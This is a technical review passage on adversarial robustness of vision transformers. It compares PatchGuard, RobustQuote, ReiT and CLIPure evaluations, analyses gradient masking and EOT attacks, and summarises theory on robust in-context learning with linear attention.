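Adversarial training needs both normal and defective images, but the training set contains no defects, so PatchGuard makes its own. It uses a pretrained network to find the object in each image, then distorts a rotated rectangle within it. The rectangle's position is known, so each patch gets a label. The transformer then trains on clean and PGD-10-attacked versions of the normal and distorted images.

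An extra loss term encourages each token in the last attention layer to attend to many others. The idea is that an output is easier for an attacker to control if it depends on only a few tokens. On MVTec-AD, this term raised AUROC under attack from 60.7% to 71.1%. Adversarial training matters far more, since AUROC under attack was 12.9% without it.

The next table compares the figures that Nafez and colleagues published for PatchGuard with those for the defended few-shot detector. Khan and Krawczyk ran PatchGuard themselves and got different scores.

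| Dataset | Measure | Few-shot, k = 4, clean / attacked | PatchGuard, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | Image AUROC | 97.7 / 76.2 | 88.1 / 71.1 |
| MVTec-AD | Pixel AUROC | 97.3 / 81.1 | 92.7 / 73.8 |
| VisA | Image AUROC | 89.5 / 61.8 | 88.5 / 74.3 |
| VisA | Pixel AUROC | 98.3 / 91.2 | 96.9 / 85.2 |
| MPDD | Image AUROC | 76.3 / 59.4 | 85.4 / 68.6 |
| MPDD | Pixel AUROC | 93.9 / 77.2 | 93.8 / 86.6 |

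On MVTec-AD, the few-shot detector outperforms PatchGuard on every measure, with and without an attack. PatchGuard detects attacked defects better on VisA, by 12.5 points, and on MPDD, by 9.2. It also faced a harder test, with 1,000 PGD steps that follow its own gradient. Under several other attacks, including an adapted AutoAttack, its AUROC on MVTec-AD was between 69.2% and 74.8%.

PatchGuard's image-level results may still be too high, because the attack used to test it was not ideal for fooling a detector. The attack tries to flip every patch, so in a defective image it makes the defect look normal and the normal patches look defective. PatchGuard's image score is the average of its five highest patch scores, so the normal patches that now look defective can keep it high. For capsules in MVTec-AD, the attack raised AUROC from 71.8% to 79.6%. Nafez and colleagues describe a better attack,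 which lowers the scores of the defective patches and leaves the normal ones alone. They report that PatchGuard withstands it, but give no figures.

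## Robustness tests with hidden and known references

RobustQuote's protection may depend on what the attacker knows about the references, so Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima tested it under two conditions. With hidden references, the attacker has the network's weights and the whole reference pool, but computes the perturbation using one set of references drawn from the pool while the defender classifies the image using another. With known references, both use the same set.

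### The main comparison

All the networks in *RobustQuote* start from the pretrained DeiT3-T, which has 5.4 million weights. The extra block raises this to 6 million. Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima again fine-tuned for 40 epochs and used a budget of 8/255. They tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

*RobustQuote* compares its defence with a plain DeiT3-T trained with TRADES and with four other defences. ARD+PRM randomly drops attention and masks parts of the perturbation during training. FSR tries to repair features that an attack can easily change, SACNet adds a self-attention module that gathers context, and DH-AT adds a second output head. In the paper's peer review, the authors confirmed that they had retrained all of these with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs, but kept each method's own loss function.

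The table gives accuracy in percent with hidden references, for CIFAR-10 / ImageNette:

| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-T | 79.41 / 82.42 | 49.41 / 56.25 | 49.38 / 56.08 | 46.19 / 55.75 | 45.56 / 54.70 |
| ARD+PRM | 80.57 / 85.32 | 50.52 / 56.51 | 50.46 / 56.28 | 47.62 / 56.69 | 46.90 / 55.46 |
| FSR | 75.71 / 79.06 | 42.75 / 49.04 | 42.68 / 48.79 | 39.08 / 45.48 | 38.33 / 44.69 |
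| SACNet | 77.04 / 82.45 | 47.89 / 55.54 | 47.81 / 55.16 | 45.22 / 55.01 | 44.42 / 53.76 |
| DH-AT | 79.81 / 83.41 | 50.41 / 56.54 | 50.37 / 56.43 | 47.09 / 56.25 | 46.40 / 55.46 |
| RobustQuote | 78.54 / 82.73 | 59.34 / 62.55 | 60.10 / 61.89 | 59.87 / 61.71 | 47.26 / 55.97 |

On CIFAR-10, RobustQuote leads ARD+PRM by 8.8 points under PGD-20, 9.6 under PGD-100 and 12.3 under C&W. On ImageNette the lead is between 5.0 and 6.0 points. Under AutoAttack it shrinks to 0.36 and 0.51 points, which sampling error alone could produce. RobustQuote's clean accuracy is 2.0 points lower than ARD+PRM's on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 lower on ImageNette.

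The other five networks respond similarly to the attacks. On CIFAR-10, C&W lowers their accuracy by about 3 points compared with PGD-20, and AutoAttack lowers it by less than one point more. RobustQuote's accuracy does not fall when the attacker switches from PGD to C&W, but switching from C&W to AutoAttack lowers it by 12.6 points. Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima suggest that a perturbation optimised more thoroughly for one set of references works less well with another set.

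### When the attacker knows the references

When the attacker knew the reference images, RobustQuote's accuracy under PGD and C&W fell by between 3.8 and 12.8 points. The authors report that its accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of the plain DeiT3-T. The 12.8-point drop is consistent only with C&W on CIFAR-10, where accuracy would fall from 59.87% to about 47.1%, compared with 46.19% for the plain DeiT3-T.

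The smallest drop, 3.8 points, is harder to reconcile with the 0.8 points. With hidden references, RobustQuote leads the plain transformer by at least 5.8 points under every PGD and C&W attack, so a 3.8-point drop would still leave it at least 2 points ahead. The 0.8 may be the furthest RobustQuote fell below the plain transformer, rather than the largest gap in either direction. The paper presents these results in a chart, without a table of exact values.

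Most of the advantage disappears when the attacker knows the references, even though they are still clean and still show one example of every class. If clean feature values or class information made the network robust, much of the advantage should have survived. It therefore exists mainly because the attacker can't predict the references, and the authors also say that the method relies mainly on the defender knowing more than the attacker. If the attacker can find out which references were drawn, ARD+PRM looks like the better choice, because it has similar robust accuracy and higher clean accuracy.

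### The case against gradient masking

The authors argue that RobustQuote does not mask gradients, and their best evidence is the known-references test. This test fixes the randomness, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends. If an attack fails against one fixed random choice, the attack is probably faulty. The attack on RobustQuote succeeds in this test, so the gradients for any single draw of references are usable.

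They also raised the budget for PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, because an attack with useful gradients should eventually succeed on every image:

| Budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.60% | 59.34% | 34.95% | 10.07% | 2.84% |

The steady fall in accuracy shows that the gradients carry some information. However, with a budget of 128/255, an attacker can erase the picture by turning every pixel mid-grey, and no classifier could then exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. An effective attack should reduce accuracy to 0%. The remaining 2.84% may be images that were classified correctly only because of the new draw.

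Square, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 65.36% after 1,000 iterations, so it did less damage than PGD-20. This is weak evidence against masked gradients if the references change between queries, even though the usual sign of masking is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Square keeps a change to the image only if the classifier's scores move towards a mistake. Changing the references also moves the scores, which can make Square fail whether or not the gradients are masked.

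In the transfer test, the authors computed PGD-20 perturbations on other networks and applied them to RobustQuote. They describe these networks as a DeiT3-T without adversarial training and one with FSR, but the results table lists a DeiT3-T and a RobustQuote network with its block placed after block 10. RobustQuote's accuracy under the two attacks was 62.61% and 62.62%. As the authors expected, these attacks are weaker than PGD-20 on RobustQuote itself, but only by about 3 points, so an attacker who has RobustQuote's weights but uses the wrong references does little better than one who attacks a different network.

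Targeted APGD was much stronger and left 50.34%. This part of AutoAttack pushes an image towards one wrong class at a time and sets its own step size. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes the targeted form as very effective but says it takes more computation than the untargeted ones. Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima think it works well here because aiming at one class concentrates the attack on one reference. It also makes several attempts at each image, which may matter just as much.

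The authors acknowledge that PGD-100 doing less damage than PGD-20 is a warning sign. This is weak evidence by itself, because the difference is only 0.76 points on CIFAR-10 and the longer attack is slightly stronger on ImageNette. On the other networks, the extra 80 steps change accuracy by less than half a point, because 20 steps are nearly enough. The more serious sign is that accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 60% under PGD and C&W, while AutoAttack can lower it to 47%.

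Whether this is gradient masking depends partly on the definition. In its background section, *RobustQuote* counts randomness as a form of gradient obfuscation when it causes an attack based on a single sample to misjudge the true gradient. PGD with one set of references fits that description. The authors are right that an attacker can compute a correct gradient for each draw of references, but that gradient can still poorly predict the perturbation's effect under the next draw.

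### Attacking the average draw

The attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one of about 10³⁷ possible reference draws, but can look for a perturbation that works against most of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a huge number of random choices may not make a defence much harder to attack, because a perturbation that works consistently over a moderate number of them often works for new ones too.

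For RobustQuote, the EOT attacker's goal is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E_R [ L(F(x + δ; R), y) ]

where F(x; R) is the network's output for image x with references R, and the average runs over all draws from the pool. At each step, the attacker samples m draws R₁ to R_m and moves the perturbation along their average gradient:

g = (1/m) Σ ∇_δ L(F(x + δ; R_i), y)

δ ← Π(δ + α·sign(g))

As in PGD, Π clips the result. The random error in g shrinks as 1/√m regardless of the pool's size, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

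The attention scores in the quotation module show why averaging could work. Write the key of a dog reference as μ_dog + u_dog, where μ_dog is the average key of all dogs in the pool and u_dog is the deviation of the one that the defender draws. Do the same for cats. If an attack moves the query of a cat picture by Δq, the cat's lead over the dog changes by

Δq·(μ_cat − μ_dog)/√D + Δq·(u_cat − u_dog)/√D

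The second term averages to zero over the pool. An attack optimised on a single draw partly fits that term, and that part of the perturbation no longer helps when the references change. EOT mainly optimises the first term, which is the same for every draw.

Small deviations therefore favour the attacker. With large ones, even an unattacked image of a cat may match the wrong reference in many draws, so a defender cannot make the draws arbitrarily unpredictable without lowering clean accuracy. RobustQuote's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less than one point below the plain transformer's, so the draws cannot be disrupting its predictions on clean images very much.

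The existing results also limit how much an EOT attack could achieve. For any loss,

max_δ E_R [L] ≤ E_R [max_δ L]

An EOT attacker has to choose one perturbation for all draws of the references, while an attacker who knows the references can choose a new one for each draw. An EOT attack can therefore do no more damage on average than a perfect attack with known references. If the measured attacks are close to the best possible, C&W accuracy on CIFAR-10 under EOT should lie between about 47% and 60%. The existing experiments do not determine where in that range it falls, so hidden references might add anywhere from almost no robustness to 12 points.

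Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima recommend a large pool partly to resist expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks, but they report no such attack. Neither the paper nor the peer review mentions an EOT test in their released code. The test would take little compute. With 20 draws at each of 20 steps, 10,000 images need four million passes through the network. At the reported speed of 0.17 seconds per batch of 64 images on one graphics processor, the forward passes would take about three hours, or perhaps nine with the gradients.

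An EOT test can be too weak. DiffPure adds random noise to an image and removes it with an image-generating model before classification. *ADBM* (2024) found that earlier attacks on DiffPure used either incomplete gradients or too few steps and samples. A convincing test of RobustQuote would increase the number of steps and samples until accuracy stopped falling, then measure accuracy on new draws. Such defences can already be tested with both EOT and known randomness. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes one attack that averages over independent runs of the defence and another in which the attacker knows the random seed.

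### Why AutoAttack gives an ambiguous answer

AutoAttack needs only one successful attempt per image, and each attempt on RobustQuote uses new references. It therefore searches for a bad draw as well as a good perturbation. This matters even if the network is usually right. The table shows the chance that an image survives every attempt, assuming independent draws and the same chance of a correct answer each time:

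| Chance of a correct answer per draw | 1 attempt | 9 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 63% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 13% | 1% |

Targeted APGD makes up to nine attempts on a ten-class problem, one for each wrong class. Some of its advantage over PGD-20 may come from having more attempts. The 47.26% under AutoAttack could understate robustness against an attacker who submits an image only once.

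The measured robustness could also be too high. Standard AutoAttack does not average gradients over several draws, so it does not search for a perturbation that works across different references. APGD also decides when to shorten its steps based on whether the loss is still rising, and new references can raise or lower the loss by chance. A single figure cannot show whether this error is larger than the opposite one, which makes the measured robustness too low.

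The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences addresses the second problem by using EOT with two untargeted forms of APGD. Testing the resulting images with newly drawn references would then measure how often a single submission succeeds. A simple control for the first problem would be to classify each unattacked image as many times as AutoAttack does and count how many images are classified correctly every time. This would show how much accuracy the network loses from changing references alone.

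### Choosing the references after the image arrives

A reviewer objected that RobustQuote's robustness drops by about 10% when the attacker knows the references. The authors replied that this attack requires knowing the exact images used for that inference, whereas their other tests already let the attacker know the whole pool. A company that offers the network as an online service can draw the references on its own server after the user uploads the picture, so the user cannot learn or choose them in advance.

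This is a good answer to the known-references attack, and it is consistent with the usual white-box rules, under which the attacker does not know the outcome of random choices. A defender who controls the server can reasonably treat the known-references result as a worst case that good design prevents.

Drawing the references late does not stop EOT, because an attacker who has the weights and the reference pool can simulate as many draws as necessary before uploading an image. An attacker with a similar set of images might do almost as well, since only the average effect of the references matters.

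It also doesn't protect against repeated submissions. The RobustQuote paper criticises ordinary adversarially trained networks as static, because a perturbation that works once will work every time. With RobustQuote, the result can change between uploads, so an image that fails once may succeed when resubmitted. If an image fools the network on 20% of draws, ten uploads give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to someone who keeps trying, and advises designers to avoid it where possible.

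How much this matters depends on the application. An attacker who wants to get one forbidden picture past a filter needs to succeed only once and may be able to retry without penalty. An attacker who gets only one try, or whose picture must fool the system every time, gains less. The server argument is strongest against this second kind of attacker, but even there it needs support from an expectation over transformation (EOT) test.

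### Random tokens without reference images

If unpredictability provides most of the benefit, a source of randomness without any pictures might work too. Gong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer*, tested such a defence, called ReiT. It adds a token r of random numbers to the tokens X in each self-attention step. The output is the ordinary attention result plus

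(X W_Q)(r W_K)ᵀ(r W_V)

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the usual maps for queries, keys and values. Each image token receives a copy of the random token's value, scaled by how well its query matches the random key. The random token thus acts like a reference with nothing in it.

At inference, ReiT draws one random token and computes a second whose effect on the gradients differs as much as possible from the first's. It then picks one of the two at random. With 12 blocks and 8 attention heads in each, Gong and colleagues count 2⁹⁶ possible choices (about 8 × 10²⁸). The argument for RobustQuote similarly relies on the number of possible draws, and an EOT attacker could sample the random choices in either defence.

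They compared ReiT with ARD+PRM on CIFAR-10, using DeiT-T, an earlier relative of RobustQuote's DeiT3-T, and a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | PGD adversarial training | ARD+PRM | ReiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.03 | 81.18 | 80.73 |
| PGD-20 | 48.83 | 49.37 | 49.92 |
| PGD-100 | 48.67 | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| AutoAttack | 45.54 | 46.83 | 50.39 |

ReiT beats ARD+PRM by only 0.6 points under PGD, but by 3.6 under AutoAttack. RobustQuote shows the reverse, with a large lead under PGD and almost none under AutoAttack. ReiT's accuracy is even higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, although AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD. One possible reason is that the evaluation reclassified AutoAttack's finished images with new random tokens, and some attacks that had succeeded by chance then failed. If so, the two papers' AutoAttack results measure different things.

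Other results for ReiT suggest that small random changes mainly stop finely tuned attacks such as DeepFool, whose minimal changes leave an image barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Adding ReiT to the adversarially trained DeiT-T raised accuracy from 1.04% to 26.25% under DeepFool, but only from 49.33% to 50.07% under PGD-10. In ten repeated runs, the PGD result had a standard deviation of 0.66 points, close to the 0.74-point gain. Without adversarial training, none of the six transformers with ReiT scored above 0.01% under PGD on CIFAR-10.

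The main ReiT paper, like *RobustQuote*, reports no EOT attack. RobustQuote's much larger lead under PGD may come from its stronger randomness. A new draw replaces every value in its class token, while ReiT adds a term that Gong and colleagues keep small to protect clean accuracy. When they quadrupled the term's strength, clean accuracy fell from 80.73% to 60.24%. Testing RobustQuote with random vectors in place of the reference images would show whether the images help it predict accurately despite strong randomness.

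### How an incomplete gradient misled an evaluation

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example of how far a measured robust accuracy can be from the true one. Its method is meant to clean CLIP's feature vector for an image before the image is classified. CLIPure-Cos moves the vector towards CLIP's features for a caption that names no object, while CLIPure-Diff uses a generative model of CLIP's image features. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, *CLIPure* originally reported accuracy under AutoAttack of 91.1% for CLIPure-Cos and 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff.

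Both versions take several steps of the form

z_(t+1) = z_t + η ∇log p(z_t)

where z_t is the feature vector after t steps and p scores how natural it looks. To attack the whole system, the attacker needs the derivative of each step, which is I + ηH, where H contains the second derivatives of log p. A default software setting caused the attack to treat ∇log p as a constant, so it lost the ηH term. In CLIPure-Cos, η was 30, and the missing term may have been the larger part of the derivative.

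In a correction added to their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the Square attack reduced CLIPure-Cos's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.32%. They explain that the defence's large steps swung the feature vector back and forth until it ended near its original direction, so the cleaning did very little. CLIPure-Diff kept 74.61% accuracy under Square but fell to 0.1% under an attack that replaces the difficult derivatives with a simple approximation. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repeated AutoAttack with the complete gradient and measured 0.0% accuracy for both versions.

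Like RobustQuote, CLIPure-Diff uses random numbers at inference. It resisted Square, a black-box attack, but had almost no robustness to a white-box attack. RobustQuote's 65.36% under Square therefore does not rule out a better white-box attack.

The specific error in CLIPure does not seem to affect RobustQuote, which has no optimisation loop at inference. Its reference features do not depend on the input's pixels, so an attack can correctly treat them as constants. Wesego and Rooshenas stress that averaging over random draws cannot repair a gradient that is wrong for each draw. For RobustQuote, the known-references test suggests that the individual gradients work and the averaging is missing.

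### Adversarial training on a larger scale

Adversarial training without references has reached much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The network has no secret or random part for the attacker to guess. Its AutoAttack accuracy is nearly 28 points above RobustQuote's 47.26%, and well above RobustQuote's results with hidden references under the weaker attacks.

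The comparison reflects differences in scale more than the effect of reference images. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 302 million weights, about 50 times as many as RobustQuote has, for 10,000 epochs. They also used 50 million images from a generative model. A smaller transformer with 85 million weights reached 72.52% after 6,000 epochs.

Much of the improvement came from the artificial images. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, it scored 56.85% under PGD-40. With nine artificial images for every real one, it scored 73.77%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. The 17-point gain under PGD-40 required no secrecy and is larger than any that RobustQuote achieved by hiding its references.

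The optimiser also mattered: the smaller transformer reached 94.35% clean accuracy with Lion, a newer optimiser, but only 75.06% with stochastic gradient descent, which Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima used for all their networks. RobustQuote started from pretrained weights and trained for only 40 epochs, so the optimiser may affect it differently. A better training recipe could raise the accuracy of both RobustQuote and the plain DeiT3-T, and the published results do not show whether hidden references would still help a much stronger network.

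## Theory of robust prediction from clean examples

RobustQuote loses most of its advantage when the attacker knows the references, probably because the network has already learned the ten classes and the reference images add little information. Clean examples can help more when they define a task the model has not seen before. Theorists have studied this case as in-context learning, in which a transformer learns a new task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. The model receives N clean labelled examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), followed by a new input z, and predicts the label of z. The attacker may change only z.

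### How attention turns examples into a classifier

Most of this theory uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a simple one-layer model takes the new input as the query, the examples as keys and their labels as values:

f(z) = (1/N) Σ yₙ (xₙ·z)

The sign of f(z) is the predicted class. Since f(z) = w·z, where w = (1/N) Σ yₙxₙ, the attention step builds a linear classifier from the examples. For instance, the examples (3, 1) of class +1 and (−1, −1) of class −1 give w = (2, 1). Different examples would give a different w, although the transformer's own weights stay the same.

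If the ℓ2 length of the perturbation can be at most ε, the worst attack on a linear classifier moves z by ε against the direction of w, which lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the worst attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Both reductions depend only on ε and w, so adversarial pretraining can make the model robust by changing how it computes w from the examples.

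### A single layer that favours strong features

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) analyses one layer of linear attention. In each pretraining task, one of d features, the strong one, always equals the label. The others are weak, each taking a random value between 0 and λ times the label, with λ below 1. The strong feature stands for something like an object's shape, and the weak ones for fine texture, which predicts the class but which a small perturbation can reverse. The position of the strong feature changes from task to task, so the model has to find it from the examples.

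Kumano and colleagues derived the weights that minimise the pretraining loss. After normal pretraining, the model gives every feature the same weight. After adversarial pretraining with a suitable ℓ∞ budget, the weight of feature i is the average over the examples of

xᵢ (y + x₁ + … + x_d)

This average is large when a feature is large and agrees with the label and the other features. With 20 features, λ = 0.1 and many examples, the strong feature gets about 20 times the weight of a weak one. The average score for the right class then stays positive up to a budget of about 0.54, compared with 0.098 when all weights are equal.

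The result extends to new tasks with several strong features of size α and weak ones of size β. If the attacker can change each feature by about β, the normally pretrained model becomes vulnerable when the weak features outnumber the strong ones by a factor of roughly α/β. The adversarially pretrained model stays robust up to a factor of roughly (α/β)², because it also weights each feature by its size. For α = 160/255 and β = 8/255, these factors are 20 and 400, ignoring constants.

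If the budget in pretraining is too large, the best weights are all zero, and the model outputs zero for every input. With 20 features and λ = 0.1, this happens at a budget of 0.95, but the threshold falls towards λ/2 as the number of weak features grows. The single linear layer causes this failure, since a rule that picks the feature with the largest absolute value would be right in all these pretraining tasks for any budget below 0.5.

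The robustness also depends on keeping the matrix that combines queries and keys unchanged. If a user fine-tunes this matrix on clean data from a new task, the best solution is the one from normal pretraining, and the robustness disappears. Learning from examples in the input avoids this because it changes no weights.

Kumano and colleagues also tested their two solutions on pairs of classes from real image datasets. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adversarial solution raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 21% to 34% and clean accuracy fell from 68% to 64%. The 34% is not useful robustness, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 50% on two equally common classes.

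The theorems in this paper bound the average score for the right class. A few very high scores can keep that average positive while many inputs are misclassified, so the bounds do not guarantee any particular accuracy.

### Reaching the best possible robust error

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proved a stronger result for transformers with several layers of linear attention. The result compares the error rate itself with the robust Bayes error, the lowest error under attack that any classifier could achieve, even one that knew the exact data distribution.

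Each input in this model has the form

x = y U a, with a drawn from N(μ, Σ)

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The vector a comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which are the same for all tasks. Tasks differ only in U, a random rotation that may include a reflection. In each task, the two classes form clouds of the same shape around Uμ and −Uμ. The model can learn this shape in pretraining but needs the examples to learn the clouds' orientation.

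The attacker may move the new input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε (written as ε√d by Kumano). This limit must be smaller than ‖μ‖, because otherwise the attacker could move both clouds onto the same centre and no classifier could tell them apart.

The best robust classifier for a task with rotation U is linear, with weights Uh, where

h = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, and τ ≥ 0 solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε

Without an attack, τ is zero and h is the standard solution Σ⁻¹μ, which divides each feature's mean by its variance if the features are independent. A low-variance feature can then get a very large weight even if its mean is small. With an attack, τ adds the same amount to every variance, which limits these weights. As the budget approaches ‖μ‖, τ grows without limit and the direction of h approaches that of μ.

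The transformer also needs enough layers to compute this direction. The condition is L ≥ r, where L is the number of layers and r is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ whose eigenspaces contain a nonzero component of μ. If the features are independent and all have nonzero means, r is the number of different variances among them. In Kumano's simplest construction, the first layer produces a multiple of μ, and L layers can combine μ, Σμ, …, Σᴸ⁻¹μ. The direction h is always a combination of the first r of these vectors, so r layers are enough.

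Under these conditions, one fixed set of transformer weights works for every rotation U, and its robust error exceeds the Bayes error by at most a constant times 1/N. This bound holds with any chosen probability below one, and the constant depends on that probability. The rate is 1/N because the estimated direction is off by about 1/√N, and near the optimum the excess error grows with the square of that deviation.

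Adversarial pretraining can find such weights. If the model minimises the adversarial loss over T pretraining tasks, its excess error on a new task is at most of the order of

1/√T + 1/N

More pretraining tasks reduce the error in the general rule, and more examples reduce the error in applying it to the new task. The theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Kumano also proved convergence for an idealised form of gradient descent, but only for two layers with r ≤ 2 and a single trained matrix.

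Normal pretraining instead leads to the standard direction. If r is at least 2, the robust error then stays above the Bayes error by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many tasks and examples. If r is 1, the standard and robust directions are the same, so normal pretraining is enough.

### An example with two features

Suppose μ = (2, 0.5), Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and the budget is 0.6. The first feature is strong but noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, while the second is weak but very consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For simplicity, U leaves the features unchanged.

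The standard weights are (2/1, 0.5/0.01) = (2, 50). For the robust weights, τ is about 0.22, which raises the two variances to 1.22 and 0.23. The weights become about (1.64, 2.16), so the second feature loses most of its influence.

The error of any linear classifier with weights w under attack is

Φ(−(μ·w − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting ε to zero gives the clean error. The table compares four sets of weights:

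| Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, (2, 50) | below 0.00001% | 57.5% |
| Robust, (1.64, 2.16) | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| In the direction of μ, (2, 0.5) | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| First feature only, (1, 0) | 2.3% | 8.1% |

When the classifier has the standard weights, the attacker uses almost the whole budget on the second feature and moves its average from 0.5 to −0.1. The second feature has a weight of 50, so it outweighs the first, and the classifier is wrong more often than right.

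The second feature still carries information after an attack of limited size, so ignoring it is not the best response. The robust weights use some of this information and reduce the error under attack to 4.9%, compared with 8.1% for the first feature alone.

No classifier can have an error below 4.9% under the worst attack within the budget. Suppose the attacker always moves the input by τh = (0.36, 0.48) towards the other class, which uses the full budget. The centres of the clouds are then at ±(1.64, 0.02), which equals ±Σh. The best classifier for these shifted clouds has weights Σ⁻¹Σh = h and an error of 4.9%. This attack does not depend on the classifier, so no classifier can have a lower error against it. The robust weights have an error of at most 4.9% against any attack within the budget.

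The example also illustrates the depth condition. It has two different variances, so r is 2. One layer can produce the direction of μ, which has an error of 6.6% under attack. Two layers can also use Σμ = (2, 0.005), so they can produce the robust weights as 4.36μ − 3.54Σμ.

### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

The robust weights in the example have a clean error of 0.4%, while the standard weights make almost no mistakes. The second feature is nearly perfect on clean data, but a classifier can only exploit it fully by giving it a weight that also makes the attack effective. Kumano proved that this trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness occurs whenever the budget is above zero and r is at least 2. The trade-off remains even with unlimited pretraining tasks and examples.

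The single-layer analysis contains a similar trade-off. Suppose the strong feature points to the wrong class in 10% of inputs, for example because part of the object is hidden, while the weak features are always right. With α/β = 20, the normally pretrained model classifies every clean input correctly once there are more than 20 weak features. With fewer than 320 weak features, the adversarially pretrained model still follows the strong feature and misclassifies those 10%.

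Kumano measured the trade-off in simulations with 100 features, r = 10, ten layers and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The models trained on 1,000 tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs, as clean / robust:

| Examples | Normal pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6 / 63.5 | 84.8 / 67.8 |
| 100 | 98.0 / 45.1 | 93.6 / 76.6 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 / 45.1 | 94.0 / 77.6 |

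With more examples, the normally pretrained model became more accurate on clean inputs but less robust, although its robust accuracy varied by 13 to 16 points between runs in the lower two rows. This is probably because the additional examples let it estimate the standard direction more precisely, including the large weights that an attacker can exploit. Clean examples therefore do not protect a model by themselves, since their effect depends on how the model has learned to use them.

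With 40,000 tasks and 100,000 examples per task, the ten-layer adversarially pretrained model practically reached the Bayes error. A two-layer model also came close even though r was 10, so the depth condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Why robust prediction needs more examples

Estimating the robust direction takes more examples than estimating a direction that works on clean data. Kumano proved this for inputs with d features where ‖μ‖ grows like √d and the attacker can cancel all but a fixed part of it. One example is enough for clean prediction to come within a fixed distance of its Bayes error when d is large, but robust prediction needs a number of examples proportional to √d to come that close to its own.

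Take 10,000 features with a variance of 1 each, ‖μ‖ = 100 and a budget of 98. A classifier that knows the direction of μ has a lead of 2 standard deviations left after the attack, for an error of 2.3%. Now let the model estimate the direction by averaging the labelled examples. With N examples, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and μ is about 1/√(1 + 1/N):

| Examples | Lead without an attack | Lead under attack | Error under attack |
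|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7 | −27.3 | about 100% |
| 25 | 98.1 | 0.1 | 48% |
| 100 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 99.95 | 1.95 | 3% |

A single example gives an estimate that is off by 45°. This hardly matters on clean inputs, because the lead is still 70.7 standard deviations. Under attack, the budget of 98 exceeds the lead, so nearly every answer is wrong. With N examples, the error in the estimate reduces the lead by about ‖μ‖/(2N), or 50/N here. To keep this loss below a fixed amount, N has to grow in proportion to ‖μ‖, and hence to √d.

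All the variances are equal in this case, so r is 1 and the standard and robust directions are the same. The extra examples are needed only because an attack leaves less room for estimation errors.

### An attacker who knows the examples

The robust error in these theorems allows the attacker to choose the perturbation after seeing the examples. In the simulations, Kumano calculated the worst perturbation directly as

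Δ = −y ε w/‖w‖

where w is the direction that the transformer computes from those same examples. The attacker needs the model's weights and the examples to calculate w, so this corresponds to the known-references test of RobustQuote. The guarantee includes this attacker and owes nothing to secrecy or random draws.

The protection requires both examples from the new task and adversarial pretraining. The examples contain information about how the two classes differ, and pretraining makes the model give more weight to differences that are hard to reverse. The model has no information about the rotation U without the examples, and it computes the standard direction if it was not adversarially pretrained.

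The theorem requires the examples to be clean. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2025) showed that an attacker who can alter the examples can make a transformer produce an output the attacker chooses.

### The distance from real vision transformers

These results do not directly apply to RobustQuote or to the few-shot anomaly detector. With linear attention, the output is a linear function of the new input, so the worst attack has an exact formula. A vision transformer with softmax attention and many nonlinear steps has no such formula, and PGD may miss the worst attack. The two Gaussian clouds are also much simpler than photographs. All tasks share one mean and covariance up to a rotation, whereas real classes differ in shape as well as orientation.

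A token in the theory is a whole labelled example rather than one unlabelled patch. The simulations used between ten and 100,000 examples, whereas RobustQuote uses one reference per class. If those references had to define the classes, one per class would probably be too few for robust prediction.

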